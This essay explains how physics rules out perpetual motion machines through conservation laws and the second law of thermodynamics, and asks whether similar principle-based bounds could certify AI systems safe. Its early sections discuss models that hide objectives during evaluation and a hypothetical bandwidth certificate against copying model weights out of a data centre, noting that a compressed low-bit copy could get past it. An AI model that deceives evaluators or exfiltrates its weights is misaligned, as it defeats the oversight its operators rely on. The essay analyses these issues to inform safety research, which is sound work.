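# Impossibility claims in physics and whether similar bounds could certify AI systems safe

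## Background on physical laws, trained networks and proofs of absence

An impossibility claim is a statement that no system of a given class can do a certain thing, whatever its inner details. The most familiar one in physics rules out perpetual motion machines, devices that would do work forever with no supply of energy. Physicists can use it to reject a new design without tracing the gears or magnets. AI safety researchers would like equally strong statements about neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other current AI systems. They would like to know, for instance, that a given model will never deceive its users. No such rule exists. Whether one could exist depends on how the physical claims work and which of their ingredients have a counterpart in a trained network.

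### A generator refused on principle

The UK Intellectual Property Office (2025) provided a clean example of the physical kind when it refused a patent on a power unit for electric cars. In David Tibbs's design a battery drives a motor, the motor drives an alternator, and the alternator recharges the battery with enough left over to charge the car. Tibbs told the hearing that the motor drew 160 amps while the alternator gave 250. He had built a working model but could not bring it. The hearing officer, Nikki Dowell, asked whether the device had any power source other than the battery, and he confirmed that it did not. After that answer the details of the motor no longer mattered. Energy conservation leaves no surplus, so Dowell predicted that the battery would run down and the arrangement would slow to a stop. (Amps do not measure energy, since electrical power is current times voltage, so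 the two figures do not show a surplus anyway. Dowell did not need to go into that.)

Patent examiners do read applications for perpetual motion machines. Dowell read the whole specification, and American examiners following the USPTO's *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* must read the claims and explain any rejection in detail. But because such a machine would violate a law of physics, they don't need to investigate whether it works. Under *Section 4* of the British office's manual, an application based on a doubtful theory can proceed if there is a reasonable prospect that a full trial, with expert witnesses, would support the theory. An application for a perpetual motion machine cannot proceed on this basis, because there is no substantial doubt to resolve.

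Jacob (2005) recounts in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* that the French Royal Academy of Sciences had received more than three hundred papers on squaring the circle since 1686, and that in May 1775 its members voted to examine no more of them. They also refused to consider perpetual motion. Such a refusal is only as safe as the law it relies on, and in 1775 the academicians had no proof that squaring the circle was impossible. They acted on strong suspicion and fatigue, and were proved right only in the following century.

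A safety researcher can test a trained model and study its internals, but she has no equivalent of Dowell's question about the power source, where one answer settles the matter.

### Terms from physics

A bicycle tyre holds about $10^{23}$ molecules of air. A microscopic description gives the position and velocity of every molecule. A macroscopic description gives the air's pressure, temperature and volume, and a cyclist needs only the pressure. Microscopic knowledge is knowledge of a system's parts and their interactions, whether the parts are molecules in a gas or components of a network. Macroscopic laws can work without it, but they have limits. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an essay on the aims of his research at the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah (2023) points out that the ideal gas law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and that predicting such exceptions requires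 the microscopic theory.

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it can do next. In chess, the state is the position of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few other details, such as whether a player may still castle. A cycle is a process that returns a system to its starting state. For example, the coolant in a refrigerator evaporates, then condenses and returns to its original state. Cycles matter in arguments about machines because a machine that is back in its starting state cannot have produced its output by using up something stored inside.

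A conserved quantity is a number computed from a system's state that stays the same as the system changes. If six people play poker with 100 chips each, the total is 600 after every hand, however they play. So nobody can leave with 601 chips, and we can know this without seeing a card or understanding the game. This is an example of a resource bound, which is a limit on what a system can do that follows from how much of something it has.

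The poker argument fails if a player has spare chips in a pocket. Every argument of this type therefore needs a boundary, a line around the system inside which someone counts amounts and across which someone records flows. Physicists sort systems by what crosses that line:

- An isolated system exchanges neither matter nor energy with its surroundings. Soup in a sealed vacuum flask comes close for a few hours.
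- A closed system exchanges energy but no matter, like a sealed jar of hot jam cooling on a counter.
- An open system exchanges both, like a pan boiling with the lid off.

The closed-system assumption requires only that someone count everything relevant that crosses the system's boundary, so it is looser than the physicist's word "closed" suggests. Even an open pan on a gas stove satisfies it if a cook meters the gas and weighs the lost steam.

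### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Its architecture is the fixed plan: how many layers of calculation there are, what operation each performs, and how they connect. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that fill in the plan. A typical layer takes a list of numbers $x$ and computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b),$$

where $W$ is a table of weights, $b$ is a further list of weights, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one neuron. Running an input through all the layers once is a forward pass. Large models have many billions of weights.

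Engineers choose the architecture, but nobody chooses the weights one by one. Training sets them. It starts from random values, runs a forward pass on an example from the training data, and measures the error $L$ between the output and the desired one. Calculus then gives the direction in which each weight $w$ should move to shrink the error, and the training program moves it a small step that way:

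$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. Repeated over an enormous number of examples, this produces a network that performs the task, and no designer has to know how it does so.

A language model is a network that does this with text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass takes the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the pass again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes through the same weights. Many products also connect the model to search engines, other programs or saved notes, which makes the boundary harder to draw.

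Nobody will ever write down the position of every molecule in the tyre, but the owner of a network has the exact value of every weight and can rerun any calculation. The owner still lacks an understanding of what the weights do together, which mechanistic interpretability aims to supply. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field as an attempt to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

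### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One transcript is enough to show that a model can lie, but the claim that a model never lies covers every input anyone could give it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, different prompts exactly 100 tokens long. This is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly $10^{80}$, so any testing programme can test only a tiny fraction of them.

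That would matter less if results from tested cases carried over to untested ones. For a steel beam they mostly do, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. Machine learning also has methods for generalizing from a sample, but they support claims about an average over inputs like those in the sample. Olah notes that a safety claim concerns the worst case, including on inputs unlike anything in the data. He says that establishing such a claim might be slightly easier if only "deliberate" failures count, but that it is very unclear how to define those.

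Some failures may also depend on whether the model is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so more tests of the same kind do not distinguish the two. They accept testing as sufficient for showing that a capability is present and for bounds on bias or robustness, but they object to treating it as evidence that hidden objectives or deception are absent.

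One reply is that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices largely on test evidence, and that this works tolerably well. Seth and Sankarapu answer that it works in part because engineers know comparatively well how those products fail, and because physics or chemistry bounds the conditions under which they operate. Frontier AI, they write, does not yet offer the same kind of envelope. This seems right as a description of the present, but they give no argument that an envelope for networks is impossible. If someone found one, the comparison with aircraft would be much stronger.

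A claim about all cases can sometimes be proved without checking each one. For example, no two even numbers add up to an odd number, because every even number is a multiple of two and the sum of any two multiples of two is also a multiple of two. To establish a claim about all cases for a neural network, researchers can try to understand all its parts, or they can look for a law that holds whatever the parts do.

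### Enumerative safety

Enumerative safety is the hope of listing everything a network represents or computes and checking that nothing dangerous is on the list. The idea goes back to work at Anthropic on how networks store information. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues (2022) wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and proposed the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" as a promising tool. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. If the list of features is complete, a statement about everything on it covers everything the network can represent. A researcher could then argue that the network lacks certain mechanisms because it lacks the features they would need. The list would also help with dangers that nobody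 had thought to test for.

Listing a network's neurons is not enough to list its features, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. It does this through superposition, spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features. The features then interfere with one another, but when most of them are absent from most inputs, the interference is rare and the network needs far fewer neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron handled a single feature when the features were always active, but every neuron handled a mixture when each feature was active about once in a thousand inputs. Real text contains many rare features. They give the example of a language model's knowledge of people with only a modest public presence, who probably appear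 less than once in a million tokens.

One way to avoid this problem is to train networks that have no superposition. A simple penalty on neuron activity achieves this in the toy models, but Elhage and colleagues expected a large loss of performance in serious ones. Another is to recover the features of a trained network from records of its activity. They pictured breaking down a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons. The amount of computation is daunting, but the more serious problem for a proof of absence is that it is no longer easy to know how many features there are to find. Even if the recovered list is good evidence for the features on it, it is therefore poor evidence that the network has no others.

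Even a complete list of parts doesn't show what the parts can do together. Tibbs's list was complete, and the battery, motor and alternator on it were unremarkable. Elhage and colleagues claimed only that enumeration was a significant step towards ruling mechanisms out. Eight months later Olah, a co-author, described the plan as a "vague, highly speculative idea".

The standing of enumerative safety has not improved much since. The forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* criticizes it by name. Seth and Sankarapu describe a "pragmatic turn" away from full reverse engineering, notably at Google DeepMind, after the main tool for recovering features did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. They treat Anthropic as the chief exception. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) has a section on "dark matter", the field's term for network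 activity that the features found so far do not explain.

### The four parts of a physical certificate

A certificate is a proof or argument that a system will not do a stated thing under stated conditions. Enumerative safety would produce one out of microscopic knowledge. The refusal of Tibbs's generator rests on a different kind, which needs almost none, and it has four parts:

1. A quantity that someone can compute or measure for the system. For the generator this is energy.
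2. A law governing the quantity, which holds whatever the parts do. Here it is the conservation of energy.
3. A boundary, with every flow across it counted. Dowell's question about another power source was a question about the boundary.
4. A forbidden event that needs more of the quantity than is available. The generator would have to charge a car and keep its own battery full, on no more energy than the battery held at the start.

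All four have to be in place, and each can fail separately, as a hypothetical AI case shows. Suppose a company wants to certify that nobody, including the model, can send a copy of the model's weights out of a data centre over the network within 30 days. The model has 100 billion weights at two bytes each, or 200 gigabytes. The only outgoing line carries at most one gigabyte a day, or 30 gigabytes over the period. The quantity is data, the law is that a line carries no more than its capacity, and the event seems to need over six times what is available. This argument requires no knowledge of the model's goals or circuits.

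An unrecorded second cable across the boundary would defeat the certificate. A less obvious weakness is that 200 gigabytes is the size of an exact copy, and a thief might settle for a rough one. Thirty gigabytes is room for 2.4 bits per weight, and engineers already run models rounded to between two and three bits per weight, with some loss of quality. To repair the certificate, the company would have to show that no usable copy fits into 30 gigabytes, which is much harder to prove than the capacity of a cable.

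## How physics rules out a machine without examining its parts

Physicists classify perpetual motion machines by the law they would break. A machine of the first kind would do work with no supply of energy, as Tibbs expected his generator to do. Conservation of energy rules this out. A machine of the second kind would turn heat from its surroundings into work without anything colder to discharge heat into. A ship that drove its propellers by cooling the sea would be an example. It would conserve energy, but the second law of thermodynamics rules it out.

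### Work from nothing

The argument against work from nothing is short:

1. A machine's energy $E$ depends only on its present state, and not on how it got there.
2. Its energy changes only by what crosses its boundary. If heat and work are the only flows, then $\Delta E = Q - W$, where $Q$ is the net heat that enters and $W$ is the net work that comes out.
3. At the end of a cycle the machine is back in its starting state, so $\Delta E = 0$ and $W = Q$.

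If no heat comes in, the machine does no net work. Energy from any fuel or electric current goes on the same side of the equation as $Q$. A machine that never returns to its starting state does no better in the long run, because it can only use up what it has stored. A battery holding 60 kilowatt-hours can supply 10 kilowatts for at most six hours, whatever circuit is attached to it.

The classic candidate for a perpetual motion machine is the overbalanced wheel, whose weights shift as it turns. Jenkins (2013), in *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man*, traces it to the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II in the 12th century. In a version the Marquess of Worcester conceived around 1640, the weights on the right always hang further from the centre than those on the left, which he believed would keep the wheel turning forever.

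The cycle argument applies to each weight on the wheel. When a 2 kg weight descends 1.5 metres, gravity does about 29 joules of work on it. Raising it 1.5 metres again takes the same amount of energy, whatever path it takes. After a full turn every weight is back at its old height, so gravity has done no net work, and friction has removed some energy. The wheel must therefore be turning more slowly than before. In 1721 John Desaguliers, the Royal Society's curator of experiments, made essentially the same argument, that a device moved only by gravity has to keep lowering its centre of mass, while a wheel keeps bringing it back up.

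One can also calculate the turning force of each weight and add up the results, as Jenkins notes Maurice Stewart did for Worcester's wheel in 1981. That calculation explains more about Worcester's wheel than the energy argument does, but it has to be redone if an inventor moves a hinge, while the energy argument still applies unchanged.

The argument depends on energy being the right quantity. In the 1710s Willem 's Gravesande, a professor at Leiden, used reasoning of the same form to conclude that gravity could power perpetual motion. He assumed, following Descartes, that collisions conserve mass times speed. A body that falls from height $h$ reaches the speed $\sqrt{2gh}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, so a fall of four feet gives only twice the speed of a fall of one foot. If a one-foot fall gives the body one unit of motion, raising it four feet takes two units. But if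 the body comes down in four drops of one foot and transfers its motion at each step, it yields four units. Two of these lift it back to the top, and the other two can do work.

The arithmetic is correct, but the premise is false. 's Gravesande dropped weights into wax and soft clay and concluded from the depth of the dents that what a falling body can deliver grows in proportion to the height of the fall, and so to the square of the speed. By that measure, four one-foot drops yield four units, which is exactly what the lift requires. He withdrew the argument in 1722.

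's Gravesande continued to support a wheel that Johann Bessler, who called himself Orffyreus, had built for the ruler of Hesse-Kassel, with a cloth cover over the mechanism. In a test in 1717–18 the ruler had the room sealed for several weeks, and when his people opened it the wheel was turning rapidly. Energy conservation implies that energy was reaching the wheel from somewhere, despite the seals on the door. 's Gravesande decided that Orffyreus had found a new force of nature. In 1727 Orffyreus's maid ran away and reported that she and other members of the household had always turned the wheels from the next room. Jenkins thinks nobody can now establish exactly how they did it, though her account fits an engineer's earlier allegation that one of the supporting posts was hollow and hid a drive.

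### Where conserved quantities come from

The argument about the wheel relied on the fact that lifting a weight against gravity takes as much energy as lowering it releases. Suppose instead that gravity pulled on a weight with 20 newtons to the right of the axle and only 19 to the left. Lowering the weight 1.5 metres on the right would release 30 joules, raising it again on the left would take 28.5, and the wheel would gain 1.5 joules per weight on every turn. Newton's third law, that action equals reaction, is enough to conserve momentum. Jenkins points out that conserving energy requires a further assumption about forces, which the astronomer George Airy stressed in 1830. In modern terms, each force must be the slope of a single energy function of the positions, and no such function exists for the lopsided gravity.

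In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether published a theorem that shows where conserved quantities come from. It applies to any system whose laws of motion follow from an action. The action is a number assigned to each conceivable history of the system, and small changes to the actual history leave that number unchanged to first order. If a continuous shift leaves the action the same, the system conserves some quantity, and the theorem gives a formula for it. Energy is conserved if the laws are the same today as tomorrow, momentum if they are the same here as a metre to the left, and angular momentum if they are the same in every direction.

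The case of momentum is easy to derive for two particles on a line. Let their positions be $x_1$ and $x_2$, and suppose that the energy of their interaction, $U$, depends only on their separation $r = x_1 - x_2$. Moving both particles a metre to the left does not change $r$, so it does not change $U$. That is the symmetry. The force on a particle is minus the rate at which $U$ changes as that particle moves. Moving particle 1 forward increases $r$, and moving particle 2 forward decreases it, so the two forces are

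$$F_1 = -\frac{dU}{dr}, \qquad F_2 = +\frac{dU}{dr}.$$

Force is the rate of change of momentum. Adding the two gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2\right) = F_1 + F_2 = 0.$$

The derivation never used a formula for $U$. The particles could attract each other as planets do, repel each other as like charges do, or interact through an undiscovered force, and their total momentum would still stay constant. Suppose two skaters of 60 kg and 40 kg stand still on smooth ice and push apart. If the heavier one leaves at 2 metres per second, the lighter one leaves at 3 metres per second, regardless of how their muscles produce the push.

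The result depends on the symmetry. If a spring ties particle 1 to a wall, the energy depends on the pair's position as well as its separation, so the pair's momentum changes. Total momentum is constant only if the boundary includes the wall and whatever the wall stands on.

The same reasoning applies to energy, with time in place of position. Energy is conserved because the laws of mechanics do not change over time. If gravity were weaker every night, an operator could raise weights at night, lower them by day and gain energy each time.

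Noether's theorem applies only when the shift is continuous and the laws come from an action. A continuous shift can be made as small as one likes, which rules out mirror reflections. The equation for a block sliding to a halt on a table does not come from an action in the ordinary way, and the block loses energy. Counting the molecules of the block and the table accounts for the missing energy as heat. The theorem also does not yield the second law of thermodynamics, which has a statistical basis and comes from no symmetry.

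### The Paris Academy's refusal

When the French Academy refused in 1775 to consider perpetual motion, its members had neither Noether's theorem nor a general law of energy. A paper on squaring the circle by La Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans, prompted the decision on 3 May. According to Jacob, he put $\pi$ at 256/81, or about 3.16, using his own rule that the square root of a quantity is one eighth of it. The Academy had criticized an earlier attempt of his in 1772. The vote in the minutes concerns only the circle, but Jacob reports that the ban also covered trisecting the angle and perpetual motion.

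The Academy's published reasons were about squaring the circle and only partly mathematical. James Gregory and Newton had argued that no general method could square an arbitrary sector of a circle, which made success with the whole circle unlikely. The other reasons were practical. More than 70 years of experience had taught the academicians that refuting circle-squarers did not dissuade them. A popular rumour held that governments had promised large rewards for a solution. The academicians also wrote that the obsession had been disastrous for several families. Jacob thinks they exaggerated this harm, since barely ten of the roughly 150 circle-squarers she identified behaved unreasonably. D'Alembert led the members who favoured a ban, while others wanted to educate the circle-squarers.

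The Academy's refusal to consider perpetual motion machines did not rest only on fatigue, because mechanics since Galileo and Huygens had included good arguments against wheels driven by falling weights. But in 1775 nobody had a comparable argument against perpetual motion machines that run on heat. A refusal that also covered those machines went beyond what the physics of the day could support, and nearly half a century passed before anyone supplied the missing argument.

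### Work from the heat of a single reservoir

A kilogram of seawater releases about 4,000 joules when it cools by one degree, so a ship powered by cooling the sea would have plenty of energy to draw on. But the second law of thermodynamics rules it out. In the form associated with Lord Kelvin, the law is that no machine can work in a cycle whose only effect is to turn heat from a single reservoir into work. A reservoir is a body so large that its temperature stays the same when heat enters or leaves it.

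The words "cycle" and "only effect" are essential. Gas that pushes out a piston while a reservoir keeps it warm can turn all the heat it absorbs into work. But the gas ends up expanded, and compressing it again at the same temperature takes at least as much work as the expansion produced. A machine can also run on changes in its surroundings without breaking any physical law. In the 1760s James Cox built a clock that ran on changes in atmospheric pressure, which he presented as a perpetual motion machine.

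The argument that turns this prohibition into a number comes from the French engineer Sadi Carnot. Carnot (1824), in *Reflections on the motive power of heat*, asked whether improvements to the steam engine had a limit, and whether some other fluid might do better than steam. He complained that engineers were still improving engines almost by chance, and he wanted principles that would hold for every imaginable heat engine. In modern form his argument has these premises:

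1. Energy is conserved. An engine that takes heat $Q_h$ from a hot reservoir in each cycle and rejects $Q_c$ to a cold one does work $W = Q_h - Q_c$. Its efficiency is $W/Q_h$.
2. There can be, at least as an ideal limit, a reversible engine. Run backwards, it has the same flows in the opposite directions, and so uses work to move heat from cold to hot.
3. The efficiency of this reversible engine is $1 - T_c/T_h$, where $T_c$ and $T_h$ are the temperatures of the reservoirs in kelvin, counted from absolute zero.
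4. One engine can drive another between the same two reservoirs.
5. No machine can do what Kelvin's statement forbids.

Carnot described an engine for premise 2, a cylinder of air with a piston. The air expands in contact with the hot body, then expands further without contact until it cools to the temperature of the cold body. The piston then compresses the air in contact with the cold body, and finally compresses it without contact until it is as hot as at the start. The engine is reversible because bodies of noticeably different temperature never touch. Heat that flows across a temperature gap does no work that someone could use to send it back.

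Premise 3 comes from a calculation about an ideal gas. When $n$ moles of gas expand from volume $V_1$ to $V_2$ at temperature $T_h$, they absorb heat $Q_h = nRT_h \ln(V_2/V_1)$, where $R$ is the gas constant. The two strokes without heat contact multiply both volumes by the same factor, so the compression at $T_c$ covers the same ratio of volumes and rejects heat $Q_c = nRT_c \ln(V_2/V_1)$. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $Q_c/Q_h = T_c/T_h$.

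For reservoirs at 600 K and 300 K (327 °C and 27 °C), the efficiency limit is $1 - 300/600$, or 50%. Suppose an inventor announces an engine with an efficiency of 60%. For every 1,000 joules of heat it takes from the hot reservoir, it would do 600 joules of work and reject 400 joules of heat to the cold one. If 500 joules of that work drove a Carnot engine backwards, the Carnot engine would take 500 joules of heat from the cold reservoir and deliver 1,000 joules to the hot one. The energy transfers for one cycle of both machines, in joules, are as follows.

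| | Hot reservoir gains | Cold reservoir gains | Work delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed 60% engine | −1,000 | +400 | +600 |
| Carnot engine in reverse | +1,000 | −500 | −500 |
| Both together | 0 | −100 | +100 |

Each row adds up to zero, so energy is conserved. But the hot reservoir and both machines end in the state they started in, and the only net change is that 100 joules of heat from the cold reservoir have become 100 joules of work. This violates Kelvin's statement, so the 60% engine cannot exist.

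The same argument applies to any efficiency above the limit, not just 60%. An engine with efficiency $\eta$ above the limit $\eta_C$ would leave $(\eta - \eta_C)\,Q_h$ of work drawn from the cold reservoir alone, and even one joule of such work would violate the second law. An engine below the limit is allowed. If its efficiency is 40%, it supplies 400 of the 500 joules that the reversed Carnot engine needs. The other 100 joules of work have to come from outside, and they end up as heat in the cold reservoir. The second law permits this because work can always be turned into heat.

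Carnot believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, which passed through an engine from hot to cold without being used up. On that view, an engine more efficient than a reversible one would produce work from nothing, because it could drive the reversible engine backward, return all the caloric to the hot side, and still have work left over. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and Kelvin put the argument in its present form, which treats heat as energy. The surplus work would then come from heat in the cold reservoir, which energy conservation allows, so the proof also needs the second law of thermodynamics.

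### What the limit depends on

The table describes the supposed engine with only three numbers. The engine might run on steam, air, alcohol vapour or a metal bar that lengthens and shortens, all of which Carnot mentions. He concluded that the motive power of heat "is independent of the agents employed to realize it".

Premise 3 uses a gas only to simplify the calculation. If a reversible engine with a different working substance had a different efficiency, the more efficient of the two could drive the other backwards, and the pair would turn heat from the cold reservoir into work, as in the table. All reversible engines between the same reservoirs must therefore have the same efficiency, so we can calculate it using the substance with the simplest equations.

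The argument does depend on the temperatures, the flows across the boundary, and the completion of the cycle. If the measurement of 60% were accurate, the inventor must have got one of these wrong. He might be discharging heat into an unmentioned reservoir at 240 K, and the limit for reservoirs at 600 K and 240 K is 60%. The engine might have a second supply of energy, as in Orffyreus's wheel. Or it might be using up a tank of compressed gas, in which case it has not returned to its starting state and its performance will not last.

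The limit also applies only to engines that turn heat into work. A fuel cell makes electricity directly from a chemical reaction and can do so at a single temperature, where the formula would give an efficiency of zero. The second law still limits fuel cells, but that limit is calculated differently, so applying the 50% figure to them would misuse a valid theorem.

The theorem doesn't measure how good a particular engine in its class is. An engine with 45% efficiency and one with 5% both satisfy it. Even Carnot's ideal engine would be impractical, because heat flows extremely slowly across a vanishingly small temperature difference, so the engine delivers almost no power. The theorem also shows the inventor that his 60% claim is false without locating the fault in his design, so he has to find the mistake himself.

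### Principle theories and constructive theories

In an article for the London *Times*, later reprinted as *What Is the Theory of Relativity?*, Albert Einstein (1919) called theories that work like this principle theories and distinguished them from constructive theories. A constructive theory builds up a complex phenomenon from simpler parts. His example is the kinetic theory of gases, which derives pressure and the flow of heat from the motion of molecules. A principle theory starts from a general fact of experience and deduces conditions that every process has to satisfy, whatever its parts. His example is thermodynamics, which starts from the fact that perpetual motion never occurs.

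Einstein thought constructive theories had the advantage of being complete, adaptable and clear, while principle theories had logical perfection and secure foundations. He also wrote that when physicists say they understand a group of processes, they always mean that they have found a constructive theory of it. By that standard, Carnot's theorem does not explain any engine. Mechanistic interpretability is an attempt at a constructive theory of neural networks, and enumerative safety would base its guarantee on one. Certifying a network in the way that Tibbs's generator was refused would require a principle theory, and might leave the network as poorly understood as before.

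In *The Theory of Relativity and Other Essays*, Einstein argued that a statement that something never happens strongly restricts which laws of nature are conceivable, even though little may seem to follow from it. He compared the absence of absolute motion, on which relativity rests, to the absence of perpetual motion. *Like Thermodynamics before Boltzmann*, Giovanelli's history of Einstein's distinction between principle and constructive theories, opens with a question from one of Einstein's letters: how must the laws of nature be built to rule out perpetual motion?

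In the late 16th century, the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin derived a correct quantitative law for the force on a weight on a slope from the assumption that perpetual motion does not happen. He imagined a closed loop of evenly spaced balls draped over a triangular block, with four balls on a long slope and two on a steeper slope half as long. The rest of the loop hangs symmetrically below, so it pulls equally on both sides. If the balls on one slope pulled harder than those on the other, the loop would begin to slide. Each ball would move into the place of the next, leaving the arrangement unchanged, so the loop would slide forever. Stevin took this to be absurd. The four balls must therefore balance the two, which means each ball on the long slope pulls half as hard along it as a ball on the short slope.

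That assumption was a generalization from failed attempts. In the English text that *The Times* printed in 1919 as *Time, Space, and Gravitation*, thermodynamics starts from the fact that perpetual motion "never occurs in ordinary experience". In the later translation, it starts from the universally experienced fact that perpetual motion is impossible. The second wording is stronger, since no amount of experience strictly shows that something is impossible.

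## What the physical laws rest on and where they have needed correction

The laws of thermodynamics are generalizations from experience, which includes much more than failed perpetual motion wheels. Calculations of a power station's output, a satellite's path or the heat of a chemical reaction all rely on energy conservation, and they would give wrong results if the law were noticeably wrong. There is separate evidence for the symmetry behind the law, which is that the laws of physics stay the same over time. Light that left distant galaxies billions of years ago shows the same pattern of wavelengths as light from the same elements in a laboratory, apart from an overall stretch, so the laws that govern atoms have not noticeably changed in that time.

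But even an enormous record can have a gap. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli twice defended an established conservation law against surprising evidence, and he was right about energy but wrong about mirror symmetry.

### Mirror symmetry

Parity conservation implies that the mirror image of any physical process is also possible and equally likely. Physicists had assumed this since 1925, and according to the American Physical Society the law ranked with the conservation of energy, momentum and electric charge. It came into question because of two short-lived particles that had almost the same mass and lifetime but whose decays seemed to require opposite parities. They could be a single particle only if parity could change in a decay.

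Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, reviewed the evidence for parity conservation. They found plenty for electromagnetism and for the strong force that holds nuclei together. For the weak interactions, which cause some kinds of radioactive decay, they found no evidence for or against it, as Wu, Ambler and colleagues (1957) note in *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay*.

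Chien-Shiung Wu's group ran the missing test by cooling radioactive cobalt-60 to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and using a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei. The nuclei are like tops spinning on vertical axles above a mirror on the floor. In the mirror the tops still turn the same way, but an electron that flies up appears to fly down. If the mirror image is as likely as the original, the nuclei must emit equal numbers of electrons up and down. Wu's group found that more electrons came out against the direction of the spin than along it.

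Pauli wrote that he did not believe "the Lord is a weak left-hander", meaning that he expected the weak force to obey mirror symmetry. Two days later, as the American Physical Society's *October 1956* (2022) recounts, the first data showed that he was wrong, and he wrote again to ask how certain the news was. Physicists turned to a more complicated symmetry, in which the mirror also swaps particles for antiparticles, but an experiment on particles called kaons refuted it in 1964.

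The old evidence for parity conservation was sound, and as far as anyone can tell, the law still holds for electromagnetism and the strong force. Physicists were wrong to assume that it also held for the weak force, where nobody had tested it.

### The missing energy in beta decay

In beta decay a nucleus turns into a different one and emits an electron. The two nuclei differ by a fixed amount of energy, so every electron from a given kind of nucleus should carry the same energy, but the measured energies range from almost nothing up to a maximum. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested whether the electrons all started with the maximum and lost some on the way out. They enclosed a radioactive source in a calorimeter, a heat-measuring vessel, thick enough to stop every electron. If all the electrons had started with the maximum, the calorimeter would have recorded about 1.05 million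 electronvolts per decay. It recorded about 0.35 million, which matched the average energy of the emerging electrons.

Niels Bohr was ready to give up energy conservation for these decays, or to let it hold only on average. He had proposed something similar for light and electrons in 1924, and experiments had refuted it within about a year. Pauli instead suggested in December 1930 that a second particle, electrically neutral and very light, carried off the rest of the energy and passed through the calorimeter. Physicists now call it the neutrino.

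A conservation law can be reconciled with any measurement by assuming an unseen flow across the boundary, so the suggestion had little scientific value until it led to a testable prediction. If the electron shares a fixed total energy with a second particle, its energy should have a sharp upper limit at that total, and it does. Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory used the neutrino to explain the distribution of the electrons' energies. Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected neutrinos from a nuclear reactor in June 1956, the month Lee and Yang submitted their paper on parity.

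Energy conservation depends on conditions being the same at all times, which is not true of an expanding universe. Light from distant galaxies loses energy as the expansion stretches it, and general relativity has no general definition of the universe's total energy that would account for the loss elsewhere. This exception does not help Tibbs, because the expansion has no detectable effect on the scale of a car.

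### Maxwell's demon

The second law has exceptions of a different kind, because it is statistical. In quantitative form, the law is that the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. A reservoir at temperature $T$ gains entropy $Q/T$ when it absorbs heat $Q$ and loses the same amount when it gives up that heat. In microscopic terms, entropy is $k$ times the logarithm of the number of molecular arrangements compatible with what we can observe, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin.

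In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards an opening between two vessels of air. It lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so that one side heats up and the other cools, with almost no work done. An engine could then run on the difference. Leo Szilard reduced the problem in 1929 to a box containing one molecule, surrounded by a reservoir at temperature $T$:

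1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box.
2. It finds out which half the molecule is in and records the answer, which takes one bit of memory.
3. It places a piston against the partition on the empty side and removes the partition. The molecule pushes the piston back until it has the whole box again.

The gas formula in Carnot's argument gives $kT \ln 2$ of work, or about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at 300 K, when a one-molecule gas doubles in volume. The energy for this work comes from the reservoir's heat. The box is back in its starting state, so the demon seems to have built the machine that Kelvin's statement forbids.

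Szilard and Léon Brillouin looked for an entropy increase in the measurement. Brillouin calculated the entropy produced by the light that the demon needs to see the molecule. The more popular answer today comes from Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett of IBM. The demon's memory still holds the record, so the cycle is not complete until the demon erases it. Erasure turns two possible states, "left" and "right", into a single blank one. Landauer argued in 1961 that the entropy lost by the memory must appear elsewhere, normally as heat of at least $kT \ln 2$ per random bit, and this minimum equals the work the demon gained.

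### Whether the rescue is circular

In *Exorcist XIV*, the philosophers Earman and Norton (1999) objected that this explanation cannot protect the second law. If the gas and the demon together already obey the law, the demon must fail, and the appeal to information only describes how it fails. If they don't, Landauer's principle is a new physical postulate and needs independent evidence, which Earman and Norton could not find in the literature.

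In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011), Bennett grants that the objection has "some justice" and calls the principle in a sense a restatement of the second law. He defends it as a teaching tool because it corrects the belief that every act of measuring or copying must dissipate about $kT$ of energy. He argues that these acts can in principle be done without dissipating energy, and that only destroying information must dissipate some.

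Short, Ladyman and colleagues (2005), in *The Connection between Logical and Thermodynamical Irreversibility*, explicitly assume the second law and derive Landauer's principle from it. If a device could erase random bits using less than $kT \ln 2$ of work per bit on average, a Szilard engine that used it as memory would produce surplus work in every cycle, drawn only as heat from a single reservoir. Kelvin's statement of the second law forbids that, so there is no such device. The bound applies to the average over possible inputs, so an individual erasure can require less work.

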